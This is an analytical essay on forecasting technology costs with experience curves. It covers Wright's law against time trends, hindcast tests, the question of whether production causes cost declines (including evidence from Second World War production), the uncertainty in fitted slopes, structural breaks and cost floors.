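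For the technology in the middle of the collection, with a residual spread of 0.068, the formula with ρ = 0.19 gives a standard deviation of 0.24 for a five-year forecast and 0.42 for a ten-year one, assuming steady growth. These correspond to errors by factors of about 1.3 and 1.5. Fitting to 15 yearly changes instead of five would reduce the ten-year factor to about 1.4. With five changes, a five-year forecast would typically be within 15% for sodium chlorate but wrong by a factor of almost four for DRAM.

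Lafond and colleagues then compared the experience curve with the time trend, dividing the errors of both by the same spread. In the vast majority of cases, the two missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The experience curve was slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. The results were this close even though the comparison favoured the experience curve, whose forecasts used the actual later production figures, while the time trend used only past costs. Alberth's published 2008 article had found the experience curve far better than a time trend, but the larger studies didn't reproduce this.

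The errors' compatibility with the model is also a fairly weak result. Lafond and colleagues state that they tested whether their model could have produced the errors, but not whether the errors could equally have come from a world in which cost and experience are unrelated.

### Curves against experts

The usual alternative to fitting a curve is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a likely future cost and a range around it. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with Wright's law and the time trend by checking forecasts from various past years against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer. In forecasts for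 2030, which covered ten technologies, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did, even though the experts had been less accurate for 2019.

All the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is structural change across the energy sector, due to widespread policies and to social and market forces. All the forecasts had the same target year, so the result is evidence about only one period, and a common influence on energy technologies in the 2010s could have made most of the forecasts err in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond found a slight bias in the opposite direction at long horizons in a broader set of products.

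Experts have erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Alberth cites a 2004 review by Schaeffer, who concluded that engineering studies had always been far too optimistic about future costs. More recent forecasts for some technologies have been too pessimistic, and *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many published projections for solar power and batteries still are.

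Experts may be more useful when they rate a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts in 2024 to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need. They then converted the ratings into learning rates, using those of similar existing technologies. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The result is promising for technologies too new to have their own curve. But three technologies are a small sample, wide ranges easily overlap with actual costs, and the experts' knowledge of these technologies' history may have influenced their ratings.

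### What the tests leave out

The largest omission from these hindcasts is uncertainty about future production. All the hindcasts of Wright's law by Alberth, Nagy and colleagues, and Lafond and colleagues used the experience that the industry actually went on to gain, which a real forecaster has to guess. If solar's experience grew at half its past rate for ten years, its forecast log cost would be about 0.60 higher than if the past rate continued, and its price about 1.8 times as high. That difference in log cost is larger than the standard deviation of the ten-year forecast error with known experience, about 0.51. In Schaeffer's review, forecasts from experience curves were generally better than engineers' forecasts but still not very accurate, partly because they assumed that recent growth, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue.

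Wagenvoort and colleagues have since published a method for forecasting how far any technology that follows an S-shaped growth curve will spread, and report that they have tested its accuracy. A hindcast that used such a method to forecast production, and then forecast cost from that production, would be closer to what planners do. Until such a hindcast is done, the tests support the intervals for a given amount of experience, and intervals for a given date should be wider.

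A second problem is that 6,391 forecasts contain much less information than the number suggests. Long records produce far more forecasts than short ones. The lengths of the records that Farmer and Lafond list imply the following breakdown:

| Technology | Years of data | Forecasts up to 20 years ahead | Forecasts exactly 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 79 | 1,270 | 54 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 490 | 15 |
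| Primary magnesium | 40 | 490 | 15 |
| Transistors | 38 | 450 | 13 |
| DRAM | 37 | 430 | 12 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 370 | 9 |
| The other 47 technologies | 8 to 26 | 2,891 | 3 |

Milk accounts for a fifth of all the forecasts and 45% of those made 20 years ahead. The six longest records account for more than half of the total. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving each technology equal weight doesn't change their main results, but weighting doesn't add more long records. A 20-year forecast uses 25 yearly changes, including five for fitting. The milk record is long enough for three such forecasts that share no data, and each of the eight other records that are long enough has room for one. So only 11 of the 121 forecasts at that horizon are fully separate.

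Surrogate data correct for the overlap within each record, but not obviously for shocks that hit many products at once, because the simulation generates each technology's costs separately. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and a change in the price of oil could change many of their costs at once. The test on real data could therefore be weaker than the simulated ranges imply.

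The studies also overlap. Nagy and colleagues, Farmer and Lafond, and Lafond and colleagues all drew mainly on the Performance Curve Database, and Farmer is an author of all three papers. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. The agreement between the three papers shows that the result holds across different methods, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen with different data.

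Selection probably makes the forecasts look better than they would be for a technology picked at random. Alberth acknowledges that all 12 of his technologies had at least some success. Farmer and Lafond's test for a significant fall in cost uses data from the years being forecast, so a forecaster at the time couldn't have applied it. Nuclear electricity failed the test because its cost rose by an average of about 14% a year in their data. A product that improved quickly for six years and then stopped would also fail, and a forecast from those six years of data would be badly wrong.

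Poor data have the opposite effect, because their flaws add noise that no forecaster could predict. Farmer and Lafond therefore expect better data to improve the forecasts. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Selection seems the more serious problem for a new technology, because forecasters don't yet know whether it will succeed.

The collection also includes few industries in decline. Alberth deliberately chose technologies that were still growing, and Lafond and colleagues kept only those whose production had grown over the period covered by the data. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell by much in their data. The tests therefore provide little evidence about forecasts for shrinking industries.

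## Does experience cause progress, or does it only rise alongside it?

Production grew fairly steadily in nearly all the industries used in these tests. Steady growth makes a curve easy to extend, but it also makes the effect of experience hard to separate from the effects of time and everything else that changed over the same years. Hindcasts on such data would be about as accurate even if production had no effect on cost. A buyer who only wants to predict next year's price can ignore this problem, but a government that subsidises solar modules to make them cheaper is relying on production to lower cost.

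### Sahal's identity

In 1979 Sahal pointed out that two steady trends are enough to produce an experience curve. Suppose that log experience grows by r a year and log cost changes by μ a year, for any reasons whatever:

x = x_0 + rt

y = y_0 + μt

Here x_0 and y_0 are the values in the starting year. The first equation gives t = (x − x_0)/r, and putting this into the second gives

y = (y_0 − μx_0/r) + (μ/r)·x

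This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope

ω = μ/r

Suppose a product gets 3% cheaper each year only because its main raw material does, not because of any learning in the factory. If experience grows by 10% a year, the fitted slope is still −0.3, a learning rate of 19%. If experience grows by 20% a year, the slope is −0.15, a learning rate of 10%.

For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues multiplied the fitted slope by the average growth of experience and got −0.1209 a year. The time trend, estimated from costs alone, is −0.1213. Over ten years the two forecasts differ by less than half a per cent. Nagy and colleagues estimated the experience slope ω, the cost trend μ and the growth rate r separately for 62 technologies and found that ω was close to μ/r in most of them. This match is nearly automatic when the trends in cost and experience are both straight, so it is weak evidence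 for which of the two laws is true.

### Why cumulative totals are so smooth

Yearly production is often erratic, but cumulative production rarely is. Suppose that log production grows by g a year on average, with a random deviation a_t in each year t, and that the deviations have a standard deviation of σ_q. If this has gone on for a long time, the latest year's output makes up a share 1 − λ of the cumulative total, where λ = e^(−g). An unexpected jump in one year raises output in that year and in all later years, because growth continues from the new level. Its effect on the cumulative total builds up gradually, adding (1 − λ)·a to the growth of log experience in the first year, λ(1 − λ)·a in the second, and so on. The growth of log experience in year t is therefore approximately

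X_t ≈ g + (1 − λ)·(a_t + λa_{t−1} + λ²a_{t−2} + …)

This is a weighted average of past growth in production, and averaging removes most of the noise. If the deviations are independent, the variance of X is

σ_q²·(1 − λ)²·(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) = σ_q²·(1 − λ)/(1 + λ) = σ_q²·tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to g/2 when g is small. Lafond and colleagues reached the same formula by a longer route.

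The formula fits actual industries only roughly. For solar modules, the standard deviation of production growth is 0.202. The formula gives 0.080 for experience growth, but the actual figure is 0.133, probably because solar's booms and slumps lasted several years, while the formula assumes that deviations are independent. For sodium chlorate, the formula gives 0.015 and the actual figure is 0.006. The correction for missing early years is a likely cause, because it assumes steady growth in those years, and most of a slow-growing product's experience comes from them. So some of the smoothness in the database comes from how the researchers filled in the missing years.

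Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts only when the growth of experience changes. If the growth of solar experience halved, the yearly fall in log cost under Wright's law would be about 0.06 smaller than under the time trend. After five years the gap between the forecasts would be 0.30, but random shocks over five years have a standard deviation of 0.32. The gap would take about 23 years to reach twice the standard deviation of the shocks accumulated by then. If experience stopped growing, it would take about six years.

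Experience has grown unevenly in some industries, and an analyst can use this by adding a constant to the difference model. The slope then depends only on whether cost fell more in the years when experience grew more. Lafond and colleagues publish averages and standard deviations that are enough to estimate this regression's results roughly. The table shows these estimates for solar modules and for the six technologies whose experience grew most unevenly relative to its average growth.

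| Technology | Average growth of log experience | Standard deviation of that growth | Slope without a constant | Slope with a constant | Standard error with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.318 | 0.133 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Titanium sponge (raw titanium metal) | 0.241 | 0.196 | −0.38 | −0.34 | 0.10 |
| Black-and-white televisions | 0.130 | 0.093 | −0.37 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
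| Laser diodes | 0.824 | 0.633 | −0.27 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Primary magnesium | 0.158 | 0.211 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Wind turbines | 0.357 | 0.337 | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Polystyrene | 0.214 | 0.149 | −0.16 | +0.10 | 0.14 |

For titanium sponge, and less certainly for solar modules, cost fell faster when experience grew faster. The other five slopes shrink considerably and could be zero. They could also be too small, because errors in the production figures flatten a slope, and a rush of orders can push prices up for a year or two even while factories are learning. I would not rely heavily on any one row, but the pattern fits a mixture of learning and outside progress better than it fits either alone.

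Another comparison favours the time trend. Lafond and colleagues cite Magee and colleagues (2016), who measured experience by yearly patents and found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. Patents are a loose measure of what an industry has learned, though, and a production total might have behaved differently.

### When falling costs raise production

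Cheaper products usually sell in larger numbers, so production may be rising because cost has fallen. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, an article in the innovation research newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives an example in which experience has no effect on cost. Cost falls by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and each cut doubles demand. The industry has made 0.4 megawatts of solar panels in total, including 0.2 in the latest two years. After the next price cut it makes 0.4, for a total of 0.8, and after the one after that it makes 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The total doubles each time cost falls by 20%, which gives a perfect experience curve, even though subsidising production would not make the panels cheaper to produce.

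Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combined learning, outside progress and demand in one small model. Cost falls at the rate

h + bg

where h is the rate of progress that would happen anyway, b is the true learning effect (the size of the slope that experience really causes) and g is the growth rate of output. Output grows at the rate

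g = z + ε(h + bg)

where z is the growth of demand at a constant price, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The model sets price equal to cost and lets experience grow at the same rate as output, as it does under steady exponential growth. Solving the second equation for g gives

g = (z + εh)/(1 − εb)

This makes sense only if εb is less than 1, since otherwise cheaper products and higher sales would reinforce each other without limit. An analyst who fits an experience curve finds a slope whose size is the rate of cost decline divided by the growth of experience:

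(h + bg)/g = b + h/g

The fitted slope is therefore too steep by h/g. If there is no learning (b = 0), h = z = 0.05 and ε = 1, then output grows by 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 a year, and the fitted slope has size 0 + 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. That is an apparent learning rate of 29%, higher than solar's.

| True effect b | Outside progress h | Demand growth z | Elasticity ε | Output growth g | Size of fitted slope | Apparent learning rate | True learning rate |
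|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 29% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.60 | 34% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.20 | 13% | 13% |
| 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0% | 13% |

The bias depends on outside progress. Without it, as in the fifth row, the curve gives the true learning rate even though demand responds to price. The bias is largest in the first row, where there is outside progress but demand does not respond to price. A stronger demand response makes the false slope shallower, because experience then grows more for the same fall in cost. In the last row, an outside factor such as more expensive materials or stricter regulation raises cost by 1% a year, which hides the learning completely. A flat or rising curve, like the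 one for nuclear electricity, is therefore weak evidence that builders learned nothing.

Random shocks, which Nordhaus's model leaves out, add a further bias. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes a simulation by Thompson in which cost depends only on time and on shocks that fade slowly. Demand responds to price, so a random fall in cost raises sales, which adds to experience. Regressions on the simulated data showed an effect of experience on cost, although the simulation included no such effect.

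Including both time and experience in the regression seldom separates their effects on ordinary industrial data, because the two are so closely correlated. Lieberman's figures for the chemical industry show correlations above 0.9. When Nordhaus added a time trend, some of his estimated experience effects changed by more than a factor of ten. When Papineau did the same for renewable energy in 2006, the estimated effect of experience dropped sharply. Researchers who relate AI progress to computing power have the same problem, because computing power has also grown steadily with time.

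### War production as a natural experiment

To tell whether experience causes progress or only rises alongside it, researchers need an industry whose production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found one in American military production during the Second World War. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what the fighting required. Price was among the government's criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 the War Production Board had only three: fast delivery, saving the best plants for the hardest items, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. Orders then levelled off and fell. Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped steeply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling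 throughout, which suggests that accumulated production mattered more than the current rate of output.

The researchers assembled three data sets. One contains monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products, mostly aircraft, with some ships and motor vehicles. Another has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald located in the US National Archives. The third consists of price indices for contracts in different branches of the War Department. In each set they regressed the change in log cost on the change in log experience and a time trend. Experience and time were still correlated (0.81, 0.59 and 0.86 in the three sets), but less than in most industries.

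| Data | Slope without a time trend | Slope with a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Fall in cost per month from the time trend | Share of the decline credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | −0.253 | −0.217 | 14% | 2.2% | 67% |
| Unit costs | −0.098 | −0.055 | 4% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | −0.189 | −0.106 | 7% | 0.4% | 46% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally to falling costs. An ordinary experience curve would have overstated the effect of experience by about 17% for labour hours and by nearly 80% for the other two datasets. Once the regression included time and experience, current output had almost no effect in any of the three, so economies of scale are not a good explanation for the decline.

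These shares reflect wartime growth rates. In the labour data, experience grew by about 20% a month. If it had grown by 2% a month, with the same slope and time trend, it would have accounted for only about 16% of the decline. What's New Under the Sun suggests that a policymaker who scales up a technology can expect at best about two-thirds of the progress that the historical curve implies. Even that could be much too optimistic for an industry with slow growth and a lot of outside progress.

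The time trend in the labour data is also suspiciously fast. A fall of 2.2% a month is about 23% a year, and only four of the 51 technologies in the Performance Curve Database improved faster (hard disks, transistors, DRAM and laser diodes). Factory labour would hardly have become more productive that quickly in peacetime. The trend probably includes new machinery, research and methods that spread between plants, much of which happened because of the war. In that case, government orders caused part of the fall counted in the time trend. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly research figures for individual products. They think this omission probably inflates their estimates of both the experience effect and the time trend, though military research was often meant to improve weapons rather than make them cheaper.

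The headline result has some weaknesses. When the researchers let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the standard errors were large enough to be consistent with the original estimate. Their figures for production before the war are rough, and other plausible figures raise the share of the time trend to as much as 70%. Demand was not entirely independent of cost, since a firm that performed well could hope for more orders. On the other hand, the government reimbursed actual costs and renegotiated contracts afterwards, so suppliers had little to gain by cutting costs, and a competitive market might reward learning more.

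### What lies behind the experience

An experience effect could come from workers and managers getting better at their jobs, or from investment that tends to accompany production. The best-known case is the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in the thousands during the Second World War. In 1965 Rapping attributed the large fall in labour per ship to learning by individuals and organisations. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found new data in the National Archives on the yards' investment in equipment. His estimate of the rate of learning depended heavily on whether he included these data, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer read his results as showing that more equipment accounted for most of the gain in labour productivity. Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of the gain by letting the quality of the ships decline.

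The same archives support the ordinary curve's assumption that experience is not lost over time. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data, including the mix of ships each yard was building, to re-estimate how quickly the yards lost what they had learned. The rate was much lower than earlier researchers had reported, and may have been zero. Cumulative production would then be a reasonable measure of experience, at least over a few years of continuous work. However, Mishina found in his study of the B-17 bomber that productivity stopped improving when Boeing cut production, and he rejected cumulative output as the source of the savings. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find that pattern across their larger data set.

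Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) followed individual products at a large maker of specialty chemicals. The products whose costs fell most closely in line with cumulative production were also the ones for which the firm had run research projects on the manufacturing process. They propose that past sales shape a firm's expectations of future sales, and so its incentive to do research. Cutting a dollar from the cost of a unit saves a million dollars if the firm expects to sell a million units, but only a hundred dollars if it expects to sell a hundred. On this account, extra production lowers cost only through research, and only if the firm expects the demand to last, so a single large order could leave the cost unchanged.

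Funk and Magee (2015) found rapid improvement in technologies that had not yet been produced commercially. An experience curve cannot describe this period, because cumulative production is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The improvement must have come from laboratories, basic science or other industries. The finding does not show how much production contributes after a product reaches the market, but a curve that begins with the first sale may credit production with some progress that research would have delivered anyway.

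Progress attributed to time can also come from equipment. When Bahk and Gort (1993) accounted for the age of machinery in new plants, the effect of calendar time vanished or changed sign, which suggests that much of the outside progress reached the plants through newer machines. Plants that order more machines when production rises would get this progress sooner, so it would be hard to tell whether production or time had caused it.

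Experience can even appear to raise costs. Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017) studied manufacturers in India and found that sectors that did a lot of research tended to have negative learning rates. The study did not adjust unit costs for quality, so a likely reason is that firms in these sectors were spending their research money on better products.

### The case for learning

Defenders of experience curves can point to studies that observed learning directly. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) used very detailed records from one car assembly plant, where the average defect rate halved with each tenfold increase in cumulative production, a fall of about 19% per doubling. The records cover a year in which the plant's technology did not change, so new machines cannot explain the fall. In one example described by What's New Under the Sun, two neighbouring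 parts sometimes failed to fit because a moulded piece varied in shape, and staff fixed this by adjusting the plastic that went into the mould. A second shift started halfway through the year after a week of training, and its defect rate on the first full day matched the first shift's. The knowledge was evidently in the plant's procedures by then, so new workers could learn it quickly.

Reverse causation is a minor concern here because fewer defects would hardly have raised demand enough to explain the plant's output. Time is harder to rule out as an explanation. In weekly data, the estimated effects of time and experience had opposite signs, but this problem went away when Levitt and colleagues used daily data. The main limit is that the study covers one plant and one year, so it provides little evidence about an industry that replaces its machines several times over four decades.

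Auerswald, Kauffman, Lobo and Shell (2000) give a theoretical argument for why the curve should be close to a straight line. They model a production process as a hundred small steps. The firm tries random changes to individual steps and keeps those that make the whole process more productive. Costs follow something close to an experience curve for much of the product's life if each change also alters the productivity of four other steps, but not if the steps are independent. Output is the same in every period, so lower costs cannot raise production. However, cumulative production and time then rise together, and the model would look the same if firms ran a fixed number of experiments each year regardless of how much they made. The argument that production causes progress depends on whether making more units leads to more experiments, which seems likely in a factory and less so in a research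 laboratory.

A more general reply to critics is that if extra orders lead a firm to buy better machines and do more research, those orders still make the product cheaper, and a government need not care whether workers or engineers caused the improvement. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer accept this, treating experience as a stand-in for everything that grows with the production of a particular product, without trying to separate the causes. The reply doesn't address progress that would have happened without the orders, which is the h in Nordhaus's model.

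### Which forecasts need the cause

A forecast that assumes business as usual does not require that experience cause progress. If solar experience keeps growing at its past rate, Wright's law and the time trend give the same price whatever the cause, and Lafond and colleagues note that the time trend is simpler and almost as accurate. A homeowner deciding whether to wait two years for cheaper panels can use either, because one household's purchase has no noticeable effect on the world's total experience.

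Whether experience causes prices to fall matters once someone proposes to change how fast production grows. The table gives the median price in ten years of a solar module that costs $1.00 today, under three assumptions about how much of the past price decline was due to experience. The middle assumption, half, is close to the wartime result, but nobody has measured the share for solar.

| Growth of experience over the next ten years | Experience caused all of the decline | Experience caused half | Experience caused none |
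|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the past | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Twice the past rate | $0.09 | $0.16 | $0.30 |
| Half the past rate | $0.55 | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| No growth | $1.00 | $0.55 | $0.30 |

Past data can't show which of these columns is right, because only the first row resembles the past. A government that doubles production growth might expect a price of $0.09, but modules would cost nearly twice that if experience caused only half of the past decline. Forecasts for a recession, a trade war or the end of a subsidy have the same problem.

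An analyst who learns that shipments have grown unusually fast can use the curve to help guess this year's price, even if experience does nothing to lower cost. Fast growth is a sign of low prices if production lowers cost, and also if low prices attract buyers. A minister who orders the same number of extra modules gets only the effect of production on cost.

Climate policy models are in the minister's position, since they set how much of each technology to build and when. Nordhaus worries that a model with inflated learning rates will favour the technology whose rate is most inflated and schedule it too early. The error can be large. With the full solar slope of −0.38, halving the cost through production alone takes about a sixfold increase in experience. With half that slope, it takes a 38-fold increase, and most of the money would go on modules that the government could have bought more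 cheaply by waiting.

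## How far can a slope be trusted when it shifts or the data are few?

Even a slope that measures a real effect of experience describes one technology over one period. Two surveys cited in *Accuracy of Progress Ratios Determined From Experience Curves* (van Sark, Alsema and colleagues, 2008) show how much slopes differ. Dutton and Thomas collected more than 100 curves for manufacturing firms and found learning rates from zero to 40%, with an average of 20%. McDonald and Schrattenholzer found the same range in 26 data sets for energy technologies, with an average of 16%. *Cost Reducing Adiabatic Compressed Air Energy Storage for Long Duration Energy Storage* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives learning rates of 12% for lithium-ion batteries, 19% for electrolysers and 21% for fuel cells.

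Some of this variation is related to the type of technology. Samadi concludes that costs have tracked experience closely for small, modular power technologies but only weakly for large, complex ones. He compares solar modules, which had a learning rate of 22% and an R² of 0.93, with American wind projects, which had a learning rate of 6% and an R² of 0.33.

A low R² doesn't make a slope imprecise, though. For a straight-line fit to n points, the published figures are enough to recover the standard error:

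standard error of ω̂ = |ω̂| · √[(1/R² − 1)/(n − 2)]

Van Sark and colleagues give the conversion to the progress ratio, which also applies to the learning rate:

error in the progress ratio = ln 2 · progress ratio · standard error of ω̂

With one data point a year, the error is about 0.9 percentage points for Samadi's solar rate and 1.5 points for his wind rate. The R² for wind is low mainly because the line is nearly flat. Both errors come from the level model, so they are probably too small.

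### One technology, many slopes

The choice of data source can change a slope substantially. Nemet (2005), in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*, fitted curves to the two most comprehensive surveys of solar module prices and got learning rates of 26% and 17%. The surveys differed most in the 1970s, when the industry was tiny and it took few modules to double cumulative production. If production grew by 15% a year, modules would reach $0.30 per watt in 2039 at the 26% rate and in 2067 at the 17% rate.

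The choice of dates for the fit matters as much as the choice of data source. Van Sark and colleagues fitted a line to prices of crystalline silicon modules from 1976 to 2006, then refitted it to every ten-year window within that period.

| Years in the fit | Learning rate | Reported error (percentage points) | Cost after five more doublings, as a share of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–2006 | 20.6% | 0.3 | 32% |
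| Average of windows starting in 1976–1987 | 18.2% | 1.7 | 37% |
| 1991–2000 | 29.6% | 1.4 | 17% |
| 1997–2006 | 11.6% | 2.2 | 54% |

Suppose one forecaster in 2000 and another in 2006 had each relied on the latest decade of data. As a fraction of the price at the time, the first would have forecast a price only a third as high as the second. The choice of period affects subsidy estimates even more. Nemet (2009), in *Interim monitoring of cost dynamics for publicly supported energy technologies*, found that it changed the estimated cost of supporting a technology by more than a factor of ten.

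The windows are weak evidence that solar's learning rate changed twice, because a constant slope with permanent shocks would produce similar variation. With solar's residual spread of 0.145 and its usual growth in experience, a slope fitted to ten years of data has a standard error of about 0.14. The steepest window has a slope of −0.51 and the shallowest −0.18, compared with −0.33 for the whole period. Each is a little more than one standard error from the whole-period slope, and they are the extremes of 22 overlapping windows. If shocks in those decades were half as large, the deviations would be a little over two standard errors, which is still weak evidence after picking the extremes.

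### Testing for a break

The standard test for a change in slope at a known date, the Chow test, compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after the date. If the sums of squared residuals are Q for the single line and Q1 and Q2 for the separate ones, the test statistic is

F = [(Q − Q1 − Q2)/2] / [(Q1 + Q2)/(n − 4)]

The F statistic is around 1 when nothing has changed and much larger when separate lines fit far better than a single one. It can be misleading because analysts often choose the break date by looking at the chart, and the largest of many F values is high even without a break. The usual thresholds also assume independent residuals, so a single lasting shock can be mistaken for a break.

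Parente and colleagues, as described by Van Sark and colleagues, found a statistically significant break in solar prices in 1991. The learning rate was 20.2% in 1981–1990 and 22.6% in 1991–2000. Based on the published R² values, each rate has a standard error of about one percentage point even if the level model is right, so the gap between them is only about 1.7 times its own standard error. The fit to all twenty years gives 22.8%, higher than in either half, which can happen only if the price also dropped below the old line between the two periods. A one-off drop is a permanent shock, which the difference model allows for from time to time, and it gives no reason to forecast with a steeper slope.

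Testing the yearly changes avoids correlated residuals but can detect only very large breaks in the slope. If solar's slope really moved from −0.33 to −0.51, raising the learning rate from about 21% to 30%, an analyst would need about 90 years of data on each side of the change to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

A bend in an experience curve can still reflect a real change in the learning rate. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, finds that the curves for five of eight energy technologies bend downward: electronic and magnetic ballasts (which regulate the current in fluorescent lamps), two kinds of fluorescent lighting, and the installed cost of solar systems. It links each bend to government standards or incentives. However, all eight technologies had such programmes,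 so almost any bend would have fallen close to one in time. A comparison with technologies that had no support would settle whether the programmes caused the bends.

Forecasters can't wait for a conclusive test, so as a precaution they often fit only recent data, which makes the slope less precise. Suppose a 30-year solar record contains a known break ten years ago. A fit to the last ten years is unbiased but noisy, while a fit to all thirty mixes the old and new slopes but has a smaller sampling error. With solar's spread, the full record gives the smaller average squared error unless the slope changed by more than about 0.16, which is nearly the whole gap in the example above. For a technology with a quarter of solar's spread, the threshold falls to 0.04, which makes a short window much more attractive.

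Farmer and Lafond handle breaks differently. They don't separately model the several clear breaks in their data, but those breaks did affect the forecast errors in their hindcasts. An interval whose width comes from those errors therefore already allows for breaks of typical size and frequency, though it can't be used to predict when one will happen.

### Price surges and cost floors

The learning rate was low in 1997–2006 because the solar industry grew faster than the supply of purified silicon, which drove up silicon prices. Silicon had made up about 30% of a module's cost in 2000, so a tripling of its price would raise the module's cost by 60% if manufacturers used as much as before. At a learning rate of 20%, it takes about two doublings of experience to offset such a rise. Van Sark and colleagues expected the shortage to pass and noted that it was already pushing manufacturers to use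 thinner wafers and cut silicon use from about 13 grams per watt to 10. ITRPV's learning rate of 26% for 1976–2025 shows that they were right to expect a recovery.

A price surge of this kind worsens a forecast from the difference model by flattening the slope and raising the starting point. The level model forecasts better after a temporary surge but worse after a lasting setback. With only a few data points, knowing why the price rose is more useful for choosing between the models than any statistical test.

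A floor has the opposite effect, making the straight-line forecast too low. Suppose that a fifth of today's cost can never fall and that the total is now falling by 23% per doubling, which means the other four-fifths is falling by about 29%. After five more doublings the cost will be 35% of today's, not the 27% forecast by the straight line. After ten it will be 23%, not 7%. The floor would be very hard to detect in past data. Five doublings ago, the total would have been falling by about 27% per doubling, and the change from 27% to 23% is hardly more than one standard error of solar's learning rate under the difference model.

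Physical limits are the best evidence for a cost floor. Solar cells roughly doubled the power they deliver per square metre between 1975 and 2001, but a conventional silicon cell cannot convert more than about 29% of sunlight into electricity. Nemet objects that error estimates based on historical scatter ignore such limits. An analyst who knows the floor can subtract it from the cost and fit the logarithm of the remainder. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate the floor as a third constant, from data that contain little information about it.

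### Refitting the curve many times

Bootstrapping and Monte Carlo methods estimate the uncertainty in a slope by refitting the curve many times instead of using the standard-error formula. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* bootstraps its learning curves, then combines the uncertainty in the learning rate with uncertainty in material prices and in the maturity of each technology to produce a distribution of plant costs. However, a bootstrap only resamples the observed data, so if a ten-year record contains no price surge, none of its resamples will.

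Yang and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo analysis of the experience curve for adiabatic compressed air storage, which stores electricity by compressing air and saves the resulting heat for when the air drives a turbine. They repeatedly changed each project's cost at random by up to 20% in either direction and refitted the curve. The best-fit learning rate was 15%, and the middle 90% of the refitted rates ran from 11% to 18%. With changes of up to 30%, that range widened to about 10% to 20%.

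The choice of projects mattered far more. Fitted to all projects, the curve gives a learning rate of 33%. Yang and colleagues excluded the small, experimental plants of the early 2010s, the costliest of which exceeded $10,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage, because they expect future plants to be large. That is reasonable, since a first pilot plant differs from a commercial one in many ways besides being built earlier. But the simulation doesn't account for this choice, which changes the result most, and 33% lies far outside the simulated range. On their 15% curve, the price falls from $157 per kilowatt-hour to $92 as capacity grows from 10 to 100 gigawatt-hours. Across the simulated range, it would fall to between $81 and $107, and at 33% to about $42.

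The assumed errors also look too small. Reported costs for one Canadian plant range from $1,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt, and some of the data points are for unfinished plants. The fusion paper cites evidence that early estimates for large industrial projects poorly predict their final cost.

### Borrowing from other technologies

When a technology has too little history of its own, a forecaster can use the record of similar ones, a method called reference class forecasting. There is no fleet of earlier fusion plants to learn from, so the British STEP programme assembled a class from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport infrastructure. It uses those projects' cost overruns to raise its own estimates until the chance of exceeding the estimates is acceptably low. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* acknowledges that nobody knows how well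 overruns carry over from one sector to another.

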